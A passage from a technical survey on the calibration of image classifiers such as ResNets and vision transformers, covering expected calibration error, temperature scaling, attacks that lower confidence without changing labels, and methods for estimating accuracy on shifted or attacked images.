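ACE requires knowing which predictions are wrong, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge is a weakness for large-scale attacks. They suggest that the attacker could use another accurate model in place of the true labels. That would help only on images where the other model is right and the victim model is wrong, and two networks trained on the same data tend to share many of their mistakes. They also suggest an attack that doesn't require knowing which predictions are wrong. Someone who wants a lender to go bankrupt could raise the model's confidence whenever it predicts that an applicant will repay and lower it whenever it predicts a default.

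An attacker who only wants to cause extra referrals doesn't need the true labels at all. The underconfidence attack of Obadinma and colleagues uses just the predicted label. Emde and colleagues compared both kinds of attack on ResNet-50 at a budget of 2/255:

| Training | ECE before the attack | Lower confidence in the true label | Lower confidence in the predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.037 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
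| Adversarial | 0.090 | 0.116 | 0.135 |

The attack that used true labels did nearly twice as much damage as the one without them on the network with standard training, but slightly less on the adversarially trained network. The need for true labels is therefore a serious objection to ACE as a practical threat, but not to confidence-only attacks in general.

### When only the label matters

A confidence-only attack has no effect on a system that discards the confidences, such as a photo album that files pictures by their predicted labels. But even if no threshold appears in a system's code, people who see the confidence may act on it. Obadinma and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on a model's advice when the model's confidence was high. In another study they cite, both confident wrong answers and unconfident right ones reduced people's trust in the model, though the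 wrong answers reduced it more. A doctor who sees a correct diagnosis with a confidence of 0.47 instead of 0.92 may therefore ignore it.

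## How well calibrated are residual networks?

Residual networks owe their reputation for overconfidence mainly to the 2017 study by Guo and colleagues, which also proposed temperature scaling as the remedy. Earlier research, from 2005, had found neural networks to be well calibrated on two-class problems. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, still came close on CIFAR-100, with an average confidence near its accuracy. A 110-layer residual network was more accurate than LeNet, but its confidence was far above its accuracy. These are their results for residual networks and LeNet, with ECE measured over 15 bins:

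| Network | Images | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Birds, 200 species | 0.092 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-50 | Cars, 196 models | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| ResNet-110, stochastic depth | CIFAR-100 | 0.127 | 0.010 |
| Wide ResNet-32 | CIFAR-100 | 0.150 | 0.023 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 |
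| ResNet-152, stochastic depth | House numbers | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

Stochastic depth is a training method that skips randomly chosen blocks. The ECE varies widely even within this one study. ResNet-110 had an ECE of 0.046 on CIFAR-10 and 0.165 on CIFAR-100. On house numbers the error rate was about 2%, so average confidence could exceed accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

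A single temperature removed most of the error in most rows. Guo and colleagues also tried scaling each class's logit separately, and the best scaling was nearly the same for every class. This suggests that the logits were too large overall rather than wrong for particular classes.

They then looked for the causes by changing one property at a time. ECE grew substantially when they added layers to a ResNet or widened its layers. It also grew when they added batch normalization, which standardizes the signals inside a network to make training easier, but they tested this on a six-layer convolutional network, not a ResNet. In a 110-layer ResNet, calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay, a penalty on large weights, well past the point where accuracy was best. Guo and colleagues describe these as close associations and don't claim to have shown causation.

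### How confidence outgrows accuracy

Once a network classifies every training image correctly, greater confidence still lowers its cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all its logits by a number above 1 changes no predicted label but widens every margin, so the loss falls. The loss approaches zero only as the margins approach infinity.

Consider a two-class network that gets all its training images and 90% of its test images right. For simplicity, let the margin be $m$ on every correct prediction and $-m$ on every wrong one. The loss is then $\log(1+e^{-m})$ on a correct prediction and $\log(1+e^{m})$ on a wrong one:

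| Size of margin | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.313 | 0.413 | 10% |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.507 | 10% |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.800 | 10% |

The test loss is lowest at a margin of 2.2, where confidence equals accuracy. But training minimizes only the training loss, which keeps falling beyond that point, so the margin keeps growing and the network becomes overconfident. A larger network can fit the training images more closely, and weaker weight decay limits the logits less. Both can increase overconfidence, which is consistent with what Guo and colleagues found.

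"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" tracks test error and test loss in a 110-layer ResNet with stochastic depth, trained on CIFAR-100. Both fell immediately when the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was cut at epoch 250. Test loss then rose again, while test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have given more realistic probabilities but about two points less accuracy. Overconfidence in this network was therefore partly a by-product of training for the best accuracy.

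### Were newer networks better?

The trend towards worse calibration did not continue. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) compared 180 models from 16 families and found that several recent families were more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet than the networks of 2017. Two of these, the vision transformer (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, use no convolutions. A third, BiT, is a residual network pretrained on a large labelled image collection and fine-tuned on ImageNet.

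After temperature scaling, BiT's results were in line with those of the older ResNets. Its advantage before scaling therefore seems to have come mostly from a better average level of confidence. SimCLR, another family of ResNets, is trained first on unlabelled images and was worse calibrated than BiT at the same accuracy.

The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. BiT's version of ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.0185 after temperature scaling, whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images. Longer pretraining cut the error rate of a wide ResNet-101 from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

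Since neither size nor pretraining could fully explain why ViT was better calibrated than BiT, Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture is a major determinant of calibration. However, other differences in training could also account for part of the gap. Minderer and colleagues also estimated how much miscalibration harms a user who can reject uncertain predictions. A large BiT model with an error rate 8 points lower was a better choice than a small one with an ECE 0.009 lower, unless the user rejected more than about 70% of predictions.

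Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that the problem had since reversed. They compared ResNet-50, ViT and another older transformer, Swin, with three networks published in 2022 and 2023: ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. On ImageNet the older group tended to be overconfident and the newer group underconfident. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, was more accurate than ViT but worse calibrated:

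| Network | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 86.2% | 0.094 | 0.016 |
| ViT | 81.8% | 0.038 | 0.021 |

If ConvNeXt is underconfident in every bin, its average confidence is about 0.77. A temperature below 1 corrects this and leaves ConvNeXt slightly better calibrated than ViT. As with the ResNets of 2017, most of the error was in the overall scale of the logits, which was too small for ConvNeXt and too large for the ResNets.

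### Corrupted images

Blur, noise and similar corruption usually lower a network's accuracy more than its confidence. An overconfident network then becomes more overconfident, while an underconfident one may look better calibrated than before. Here is an invented example of an underconfident network, with and without a temperature chosen on clean images:

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence as trained | Gap | Confidence after scaling | Gap |
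|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Corrupted | 0.65 | 0.62 | −0.03 | 0.74 | +0.09 |

Hekler and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet-C, which applies 19 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. As severity increased, ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images made calibration worse in some cases, raising EVA's ECE by 0.018 at severity level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5.

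The results were similar on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's. ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet for the newer networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones. The newer networks also performed better on ImageNet-A, but its photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so it is not a fair test of ResNet-50.

A lower ECE on corrupted images does not necessarily mean that a network is better. Minderer and colleagues had already seen the same improvement in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, an underconfident family, and argued that such models are merely biased towards difficult images. After temperature scaling, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent's calibration got worse with corruption, like that of every other family they tested.

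### Medical images

The pattern on ImageNet did not hold on medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ConvNeXt, ViT and BEiT on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and scans of the retina. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets. The evidence is weaker for breast ultrasound because that dataset has only 780 images.

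When they corrupted the skin photographs, ECE rose with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the newer networks' behaviour on corrupted ImageNet photographs comes from training, especially extensive pretraining on similar pictures, rather than from architecture. But they didn't vary architecture, pretraining and other parts of training separately, and they acknowledge that the causes of the underconfidence are unknown.

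### One architecture, several levels of confidence

Calibration can vary just as much between networks with the same architecture. Obadinma and colleagues measured the confidence of several ResNets before attacking them:

| Network | Images | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 0.854 | 0.870 | +0.016 | 0.037 |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.916 | +0.035 | 0.052 |
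| ResNet-152 | CIFAR-100 | 0.883 | 0.929 | +0.046 | 0.051 |
| ResNet-50 | Traffic signs | 0.972 | 0.980 | +0.008 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-50 | Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.936 | −0.030 | 0.035 |

On CIFAR-100, overconfidence increased with depth, as Guo and colleagues had found. The increase from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 is uncertain, though, because average confidence varied by about half a point between runs. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, ResNet-50 was underconfident by 3 points.

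*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.136 and an accuracy of 77.8% for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with ordinary cross-entropy. That ECE is more than twice that of the more accurate ResNet-50 that Obadinma and colleagues fine-tuned for the same 100 classes. But low accuracy doesn't always go with poor calibration. On Tiny ImageNet, the ResNet-50 in *Beyond One-Hot Labels* had an accuracy of only 64.3% but an ECE of 0.032.

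### Label smoothing and mixup

Some of this variation comes from training methods that discourage extreme confidence. Label smoothing changes the target that the network learns to match. Instead of giving the true class a probability of 1, it takes away a small share $\varepsilon$ and usually spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes:

$$\text{target for the true class} = 1-\varepsilon+\frac{\varepsilon}{K}, \qquad \text{target for every other class} = \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

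With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities equal these targets, at a margin of $\log 9{,}001$, or about 9.1. Any larger margin raises the loss, so minimizing it no longer drives the logits to grow without limit. A network that fitted these targets and was equally confident on test images would be underconfident at 97% accuracy but still overconfident at 76%.

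Minderer and colleagues argue that label smoothing shifts the average confidence without making the network better calibrated in general. They trained EfficientNet models with different amounts of smoothing and tested them on clean and corrupted images. Before temperature scaling, the best-calibrated models were those trained with smoothing, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After temperature scaling, the model without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. They report similar behaviour for ResNets and recommend training without smoothing, then adjusting the temperature.

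Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with labels blended in the same proportions. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that this implicitly smooths the labels by pulling them towards the average label. It also proves that, for linear models with cross-entropy loss, label smoothing makes predictions less certain on average.

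*On Mixup Training* (2019) found that label smoothing reduced both calibration error and overconfidence on ImageNet. Mixup gave better calibration than label smoothing on ResNeXt-101, a deeper relative of ResNet, but not on ResNet-50. Mixup's accuracy was about 0.4 points higher than the other methods'.

Mixup can also lower confidence too much. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels*, it lowered ResNet-50's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.136 to 0.087, but raised ResNet-101's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.036 to 0.069. The ResNet-101 had an error rate of 4.5%, and overconfidence can contribute no more than the error rate to the ECE, so at least 0.024 of the 0.069 must come from bins in which the network was underconfident. Temperature scaling brought the ECE down to 0.012.

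Results like these help explain why researchers still disagree about such methods. *h-calibration* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies that report negative results for them, and notes that changing the training can reduce accuracy, whereas temperature scaling can't.

### Adversarial training

Adversarially trained networks tend to be less confident than ordinary ones. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compared 71 of them with conventionally trained versions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Most of the conventional networks were highly overconfident, while the adversarially trained ones were better calibrated on slightly unusual images. But against attacks unlike those used in training, the adversarially trained networks performed about as poorly as the conventional ones.

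*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) argues that adversarial training tends to make networks underconfident. It gives a theorem to support this and tests 23 adversarially trained models on two datasets. On ImageNet, the models' accuracy was generally higher than their confidence.

This is probably because these networks are trained on attacked images, many of which they continue to misclassify. The training loss penalises high confidence on those mistakes, so the networks learn confidence that roughly matches their accuracy under attack. If a network's accuracy is 55% under attack and 80% on clean images, but its confidence is only slightly higher on clean images, it will be underconfident on them.

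This can lower or raise the ECE on clean images, depending on how well calibrated the network was initially. In the ResNet-50 experiments described earlier, Obadinma and colleagues found a lower ECE with adversarial training, and Emde and colleagues found a higher one.

### Old and new weights for ResNet-50

Many researchers download a trained ResNet-50 instead of training their own, so their results depend on someone else's training recipe. Wightman and colleagues published more accurate ImageNet weights in timm, a widely used software library. Their recipe uses newer optimization and data augmentation methods, and a recipe that includes mixup or label smoothing can be expected to lower confidence. Comparing the calibration of the older and newer weights would show how large the effect is, but no such comparison seems to be readily available.

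Hekler and colleagues also took their ResNet-50 from timm but say only that its developers trained it on ImageNet, so it is unclear which training recipe their finding of overconfidence applies to. A study that reports a ResNet-50's confidence should name the exact weights, because the network can be overconfident or underconfident depending on which weights it uses.

### What ECE can hide

As the first worked example of ECE showed, errors in opposite directions add up in the ECE but cancel in the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* proposes a signed version of ECE that shows the direction of the error, but with the usual weights it equals the overall gap. It is therefore best to report both the ECE and the overall gap. The ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 had an ECE of 0.037 and an overall gap of 0.016, so overconfident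 bins must have contributed about 0.0265 to the ECE and underconfident bins about 0.0105.

Part of those contributions may be due to chance. If 500 test images were spread evenly over 15 bins, each bin would hold about 33. In a bin of that size with a true accuracy of 0.8, even a perfectly calibrated network would show an average gap of about 0.06, because the number of correct predictions varies randomly. Such gaps always add to the ECE, so a small test set makes a network look worse calibrated than it is.

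Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 holds 100 predictions. Half have a confidence of 0.92, and 49 of those 50 are right. The other half have a confidence of 0.98, and 46 of those 50 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Splitting the bin at 0.95 gives a gap of 0.06 between confidence and accuracy in each half.

The choice of bins can change which model appears better calibrated. When Minderer and colleagues compared BiT networks after temperature scaling, the more accurate ones had a higher ECE with some numbers of bins and a lower ECE with others. In *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So*, Moskvichev and Sejdinovic (2025) also warn that ECE is highly sensitive to binning and can be unsuitable for ranking models. The studies in this section used different binning schemes, so small differences between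 their figures mean little. The large gap between 0.165 and 0.013 is much harder to attribute to binning.

ECE also depends on the labels. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) notes that standard calibration methods assume a single correct label for each image. If six out of ten people see a cat in each of several blurry photographs and four see a dog, the dataset may label them all "cat". A network that reports 0.6 for cat would match human opinion, yet it would be underconfident by 0.4 when measured against those labels.

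Finally, ECE measures calibration only for top-label confidence. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic distinguish this from strong calibration, which requires the probabilities of all classes to be reliable. On a misclassified image, true-label confidence is one of the probabilities that ECE ignores, so it may be unreliable even when ECE is low.

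## How does calibration change the meaning of a confidence drop?

The same perturbation can cause a large confidence drop on one network and almost none on another, even if the two networks predict the same label for every image. Suppose a network gives a clean image a logit of 8 for the correct class and logits of 2 and 0 for its two rivals. Perturbation A changes the logits to 5, 4 and 0, and perturbation B changes them to 5, 3 and 3. The label stays correct under both. The table shows the true-label confidence after dividing all the logits by different temperatures (the numbers are invented):

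| Temperature | Clean | After A | Drop from A | After B | Drop from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.965 | 0.035 |
| 1 | 0.997 | 0.727 | 0.270 | 0.787 | 0.210 |
| 2 | 0.936 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.576 | 0.360 |
| 4 | 0.736 | 0.484 | 0.252 | 0.452 | 0.284 |
| 8 | 0.543 | 0.414 | 0.130 | 0.391 | 0.152 |

The drop from A grows as the temperature rises to about 1.9, then shrinks. At very low temperatures the clean and attacked confidences are both close to 1, and at very high ones both are close to 1/3, so the drop approaches zero at either end. We therefore can't predict which of two networks will show the larger drop just by knowing which has the higher temperature.

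Two networks whose logits differ only by a constant factor make the same predictions on every image, clean or attacked, so they are equally robust by any measure based on predicted labels. If their temperatures were 0.25 and 2, the drop from A would be 19 times as large on the second network. Real ResNets differ in more than temperature, but some are overconfident and others underconfident, so their confidence drops aren't directly comparable.

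Temperature can also change which attack looks stronger on a single network. Attack A causes the larger drop in confidence at temperatures up to 1, and attack B does at temperatures of 2 and above. A came closer to changing the label, since it leaves the correct class a margin of 1 and B leaves it a margin of 2. B looks stronger at high temperatures because it raised the scores of both other classes, and low-scoring classes get more of the probability at those temperatures.

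### When a confidence drop equals an accuracy drop

It is tempting to read a 10-point fall in confidence as a 10-point fall in accuracy. This only makes sense for top-label confidence, because anyone who can compute true-label confidence has the correct labels and can simply count the errors. Let $a$ be a network's accuracy on clean images, $c$ its average top-label confidence and $g=c-a$ the gap between them, and let $a'$, $c'$ and $g'$ be the same quantities on attacked images. Since $a=c-g$ and $a'=c'-g'$,

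$$a'-a = (c'-c) - (g'-g)$$

The change in accuracy is the change in confidence minus the change in the gap. A confidence drop therefore equals an accuracy drop only if the gap stays the same. Here are four invented cases for a network that starts with an accuracy and an average confidence of 0.90:

| What happens to the images | Accuracy after | Confidence after | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in gap |
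|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
| Confidence-only attack | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Label attack | 0.10 | 0.95 | −0.80 | +0.05 | +0.85 |
| Attack that flips some labels and lowers confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |

To see why the gap moves, we can split it into two parts. Let $e$ be the error rate, $o$ the average confidence on wrong predictions and $u$ the average amount by which confidence on correct predictions falls short of 1. Then

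$$g = e\,o - (1-e)\,u$$

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* uses these two terms and notes that the ECE is at least the difference between them. A label attack increases the first term by adding confident mistakes, and a confidence-only attack increases the second. In the last row of the table, the two effects cancel, so the confidence drop matches the accuracy drop by coincidence.

Ordinary image corruption also changes the gap between confidence and accuracy. *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition* (Tian, Hsu et al., 2021) reports that a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 96.0% on clean images and 72.9% on corrupted ones, while its ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.153. If the network was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence fell only about 10 points, from about 98% to 88%, while its accuracy fell 23 points.

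Tian and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the last layer. Apart from any constant term, each logit is the length of the image's feature vector times the length of the class's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. A longer feature vector multiplies all the logits by the same factor, as a lower temperature does. Larger logits keep lowering the training loss, so training produces long feature vectors for easy and hard images alike. In effect, each image has its own temperature, which does not rise when the image is corrupted.

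This explanation is a hypothesis supported by a correlation. A modified network whose feature vector lengths respond more to the image had an ECE of 0.067 on the corrupted images, less than half that of the ordinary network. The explanation also suggests that an attack could lower confidence and keep the same label if it shortened the feature vector without changing its direction. A single temperature chosen on clean images couldn't correct for the shortening.

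### Why calibration on clean images is not enough

Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to choose the temperature come from the same distribution as the images the network sees later. An attacker deliberately breaks this assumption. Suppose a calibrated network labels 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly. One attacker lowers the confidence on all 1,000 to 0.6 without changing any labels. Another also lowers every confidence to 0.6, but changes the 950 correct labels to wrong ones and leaves the other 50 wrong. The drop in confidence is the same in both cases, although accuracy is 95% after the first attack and zero after the second.

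Two attacks can both lower a calibrated network's confidence to 0.6 on every image, yet leave its accuracy at 95% in one case and 0% in the other. On clean images, a confidence of 0.6 means a 60% chance of a correct label because the network is right on 60% of the clean images with that score. An attacked image has a confidence of 0.6 because of the attack, so that frequency no longer applies.

Calibration can survive a change in the set of images. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, study covariate shift, where the mix of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image does not. They prove that calibration carries over exactly when, among images with the same confidence, the average true probability of each class is the same before and after the shift. In one of their examples, each input is a number $x$, and the confidence and the true probability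 are both the same at $x$ and $-x$. Moving inputs from the negative to the positive side changes the data substantially but does not change the calibration error.

Attacked images fit this setting if people would still give them their original labels. But an attacker can violate the condition by choosing which images end up at each confidence. Dong and colleagues also propose a training loss that enforces the condition using unlabelled images from the new set. The loss estimates the true probabilities with a second classifier built on the same network's features, and an attack might mislead that classifier too.

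*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* reports that conventionally trained networks under PGD, the iterative label attack, were more confident when wrong than when right on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. If there were only two classes, no temperature could correct this reversal, because temperature would never change which of two images has the higher confidence. The adversarially trained networks did better under PGD, but many of them had trained on similar attacks. Emde and colleagues warn that defences against label attacks protect accuracy effectively but don't protect calibration enough.

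Choosing the temperature on more varied images improves calibration under natural shifts, but it has a drawback. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on eight tasks. The test images differed from the training images in realistic ways, such as coming from another X-ray scanner or another hospital's patients. The most effective step for single models was adding a few texture photographs, unrelated to the task, to the calibration images. About one texture for every ten ordinary images worked well.

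With this addition, plain temperature scaling did at least as well on shifted images as a more elaborate method designed for them, but on several tasks it worsened calibration on ordinary test images. This is probably because the textures push the temperature up, which lowers confidence everywhere, including on images where the network is usually right. Roschewitz and colleagues studied natural shifts rather than attacks, but the trade-off shows that one temperature may not suit both clean and changed images.

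### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Hospitals and other users often have many new images without labels, so researchers have tried to estimate accuracy from confidence alone. The simplest estimate is the average top-label confidence on the new images, $c'$, which overestimates accuracy by $g'$, the gap on those images.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed the difference of confidences (DoC), $c-c'$, as a measure of how far a network's accuracy has fallen. In its simplest form, which *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) also uses, the estimate is

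$$\hat a' = a - (c-c')$$

Difference of confidences (DoC) subtracts the confidence drop from the clean accuracy, which assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays constant. Its error is $g'-g$, the change in that gap. DoC therefore does better than average confidence when an overconfident network becomes more overconfident, because it subtracts the gap already present on clean images. If the network is perfectly calibrated on clean images, the two estimates are identical.

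For an underconfident network, DoC can be a worse estimate of accuracy than average confidence. In the earlier example of corrupted images, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.65 and average confidence from 0.77 to 0.62. Average confidence underestimates the new accuracy by 0.03, while DoC gives 0.71 and overestimates it by 0.06. DoC's error may still be small for the newer, underconfident networks, because Hekler and colleagues found that the gap between confidence and accuracy changes less in them than in older ones.

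Guillory and colleagues' main version adds a regression. They measure the confidence drop and the accuracy drop on labelled sets of artificially corrupted images, fit a straight line, and use it to predict accuracy on new sets. The line can correct for accuracy falling faster than confidence. Across 12 networks and six natural shifts from ImageNet, including sketches and video frames, these were the average errors:

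| Estimate of accuracy on the new images | Average error |
|---|---|
| Same as on clean images | 0.23 |
| Average confidence | 0.092 |
| DoC without regression | 0.072 |
| DoC with regression | 0.050 |

The method did much worse on ImageNet-A, where DoC with regression had an average error of 0.389, compared with 0.476 for average confidence. Fitting the line to natural shifts instead of artificial ones reduced DoC's error to 0.293, which is still too large for most purposes. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected to cause errors, so it resembles an attack more than the other sets do, although the photographs' pixels are unaltered.

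Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which counts images instead of averaging their confidences:

1. On labelled clean images, find the threshold at which the share of images with lower confidence equals the error rate. If the network gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, the threshold is the value that 200 images fall below.
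2. On the new images, take the share below this threshold as the estimated error rate. If 350 of 1,000 fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

The score can be top-label confidence or negative entropy, which is highest when one class has nearly all the probability. Garg and colleagues compared ATC with the other estimates before and after temperature scaling on clean images. These are average errors in percentage points for a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, with negative entropy as ATC's score:

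| Images | Average confidence: before, after scaling | DoC without regression: before, after | ATC: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 18.1, 6.0 | 8.1, 5.8 | 2.1, 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 24.6, 8.5 | 13.6, 7.9 | 2.6, 4.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 23.6, 13.1 | 14.6, 10.1 | 4.7, 4.9 |
| Entity-30, new subgroups | 44.0, 26.3 | 36.8, 25.4 | 15.6, 10.6 |

Temperature scaling reduces DoC's error on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 13.6 to 7.9. Scaling changes no labels, so the improvement comes entirely from measuring the confidence drop at a different temperature. After scaling, DoC and average confidence have nearly equal errors, as expected from the algebra for a network with a small gap on clean images.

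ATC was the most accurate method in every row, but it performed poorly on Entity-30. In that dataset, the classes stay the same but the new images show kinds of object missing from training, as if a network trained on some breeds of dog were tested on others. Regression doesn't fully solve this problem for DoC either. On Living-17, a similar set of animal photographs, fitting a line to shifts without new subgroups cut DoC's error on new subgroups from 24.4 to 13.3 points, while ATC's error was 10.2 without any fitting.

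Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift without assumptions about the classifier or the shift. For example, the two attackers both moved every confidence to 0.6, but accuracy was 95% after one attack and 0% after the other. Because the confidences are identical, no method that uses only them can estimate both accuracies correctly. Average confidence and DoC would both estimate about 60% for each attack. ATC would estimate 0% for each if its threshold were above 0.6 and 100% if it were below.

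Neither Guillory and colleagues nor Garg and colleagues tested their estimates on adversarially perturbed images, but we can apply the formulas to published attacks. After the underconfidence attack that Obadinma and colleagues ran on a ResNet-50, difference of confidences (DoC) without regression would have estimated accuracy at 43%, when it was still 88.1%. After the PGD attack that Cheng and colleagues ran on a ResNet-18, average confidence would have overestimated accuracy by 85 points.

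Later methods use more information than confidence. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) combines confidence with how evenly the predictions spread over the classes, using the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities. For 100 fully confident predictions over ten classes, the norm is 31.6 if each class gets ten images and 10 if one class gets them all. The nuclear norm would therefore expose an attack that turns every label into "dog", but not one that spreads its wrong labels evenly.

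*Aries* (2022) estimates accuracy from how far images lie from the decision boundary. It acknowledges that a strong attack could invalidate the estimate by pushing images towards or away from the boundary, and describes adversarial attacks as a common concern for all such methods.

### Making confidence drops comparable

Calibrating every network on clean images before measuring the drop removes any difference that comes only from the scale of the logits. If two networks were identical except for temperatures of 0.25 and 2, temperature scaling would give them the same confidences, and perturbation A would cause the same drop in both.

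After calibration, a network with 95% accuracy has an average top-label confidence of 0.95, and one with 76% accuracy has 0.76, so the second has less confidence to lose. The drop also depends on the calibration method. Histogram binning, one of the methods Guo and colleagues tested, replaces every confidence in a bin with a single value, so a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 within one bin would count as no drop. Temperature scaling avoids this, but neither method prevents the gap between confidence and accuracy from changing under attack, so the drop still can't be used to measure lost accuracy.

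Another option is to report drops at several temperatures. If one attack causes a larger drop than another at every temperature, the choice of temperature can't explain the difference. For A and B this test is inconclusive, because their order reverses between temperatures of 1 and 2. Comparing networks also requires a common reference point, since a temperature of 2 on one may correspond to 0.5 on another. The temperatures could be set as multiples of each network's own calibrated temperature.

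The largest drop over all temperatures could also summarize an attack. It doesn't depend on the scale of the logits, because rescaling them moves the curve along the temperature axis without changing its height. But the largest drop is 0.344 for A and 0.362 for B, which ranks B as stronger even though A came closer to changing the label.

Instead of confidence values, an evaluator could report each attacked image's rank, which is where it would fall among the clean images if they were sorted by confidence. Temperature does not affect this order when there are two classes, but it can when there are three or more. In the first table, the image attacked with A has lower confidence than the one attacked with B at a temperature of 1, but higher confidence at 2.

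Temperature divides every margin by the same number, so sorting by margin solves this problem. The fraction of the clean margin that remains after an attack doesn't depend on temperature either. It is 1/6 after A and 1/3 after B, which correctly ranks A as closer to flipping the label. But this ratio is unstable when the clean margin is close to zero, and it doesn't show how much further the attacker would have to change the image.

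Ranks also discard the size of a change, so a large loss of margin and a small one can move an image past the same number of others. Ranks are hard to compare between networks, too. A network with 76% accuracy misclassifies the 24% of clean images with the lowest margins, so it also misclassifies an attacked image that lands at the tenth percentile. A network with 95% accuracy still classifies an image at that percentile correctly.

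## Does overconfidence make a network look harder to attack?

Two networks whose logits differ only in scale are equally robust, but an attack can succeed on one and fail on the other because most attacks use confidence to decide how to change the image. If confidence stays almost exactly 1 whatever the attacker tries, it gives little information about which changes help. Extreme overconfidence can therefore lower the error rate measured under attack without making the network more robust.

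### Confidence as a search signal

Confidence can be used both to score a finished attack and to guide the attack while it runs. Even a paper that reports only error rates usually uses an attack guided by confidence, because maximizing the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, minimizes the true-label confidence $p_y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, note that guiding an attack by confidence helps against defences with a random component, where the label can change from run to run and a single wrong answer is weak evidence that the attack succeeded.

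The gradient of the loss shows what the search depends on. If $p_j$ is the probability of class $j$ and $z_j$ its logit, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathrm{CE} = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x (z_j - z_y)$$

Each rival class has a weight equal to its probability, and the weights add up to $1-p_y$. With two classes and a margin of $m$, the only weight is $1/(1+e^m)$, which is also the size of the gradient with respect to the correct logit:

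| Margin | Weight of the rival class | Confidence in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.993 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.99995 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | exactly 1 |
| 110 | rounds to 0 | exactly 1 |

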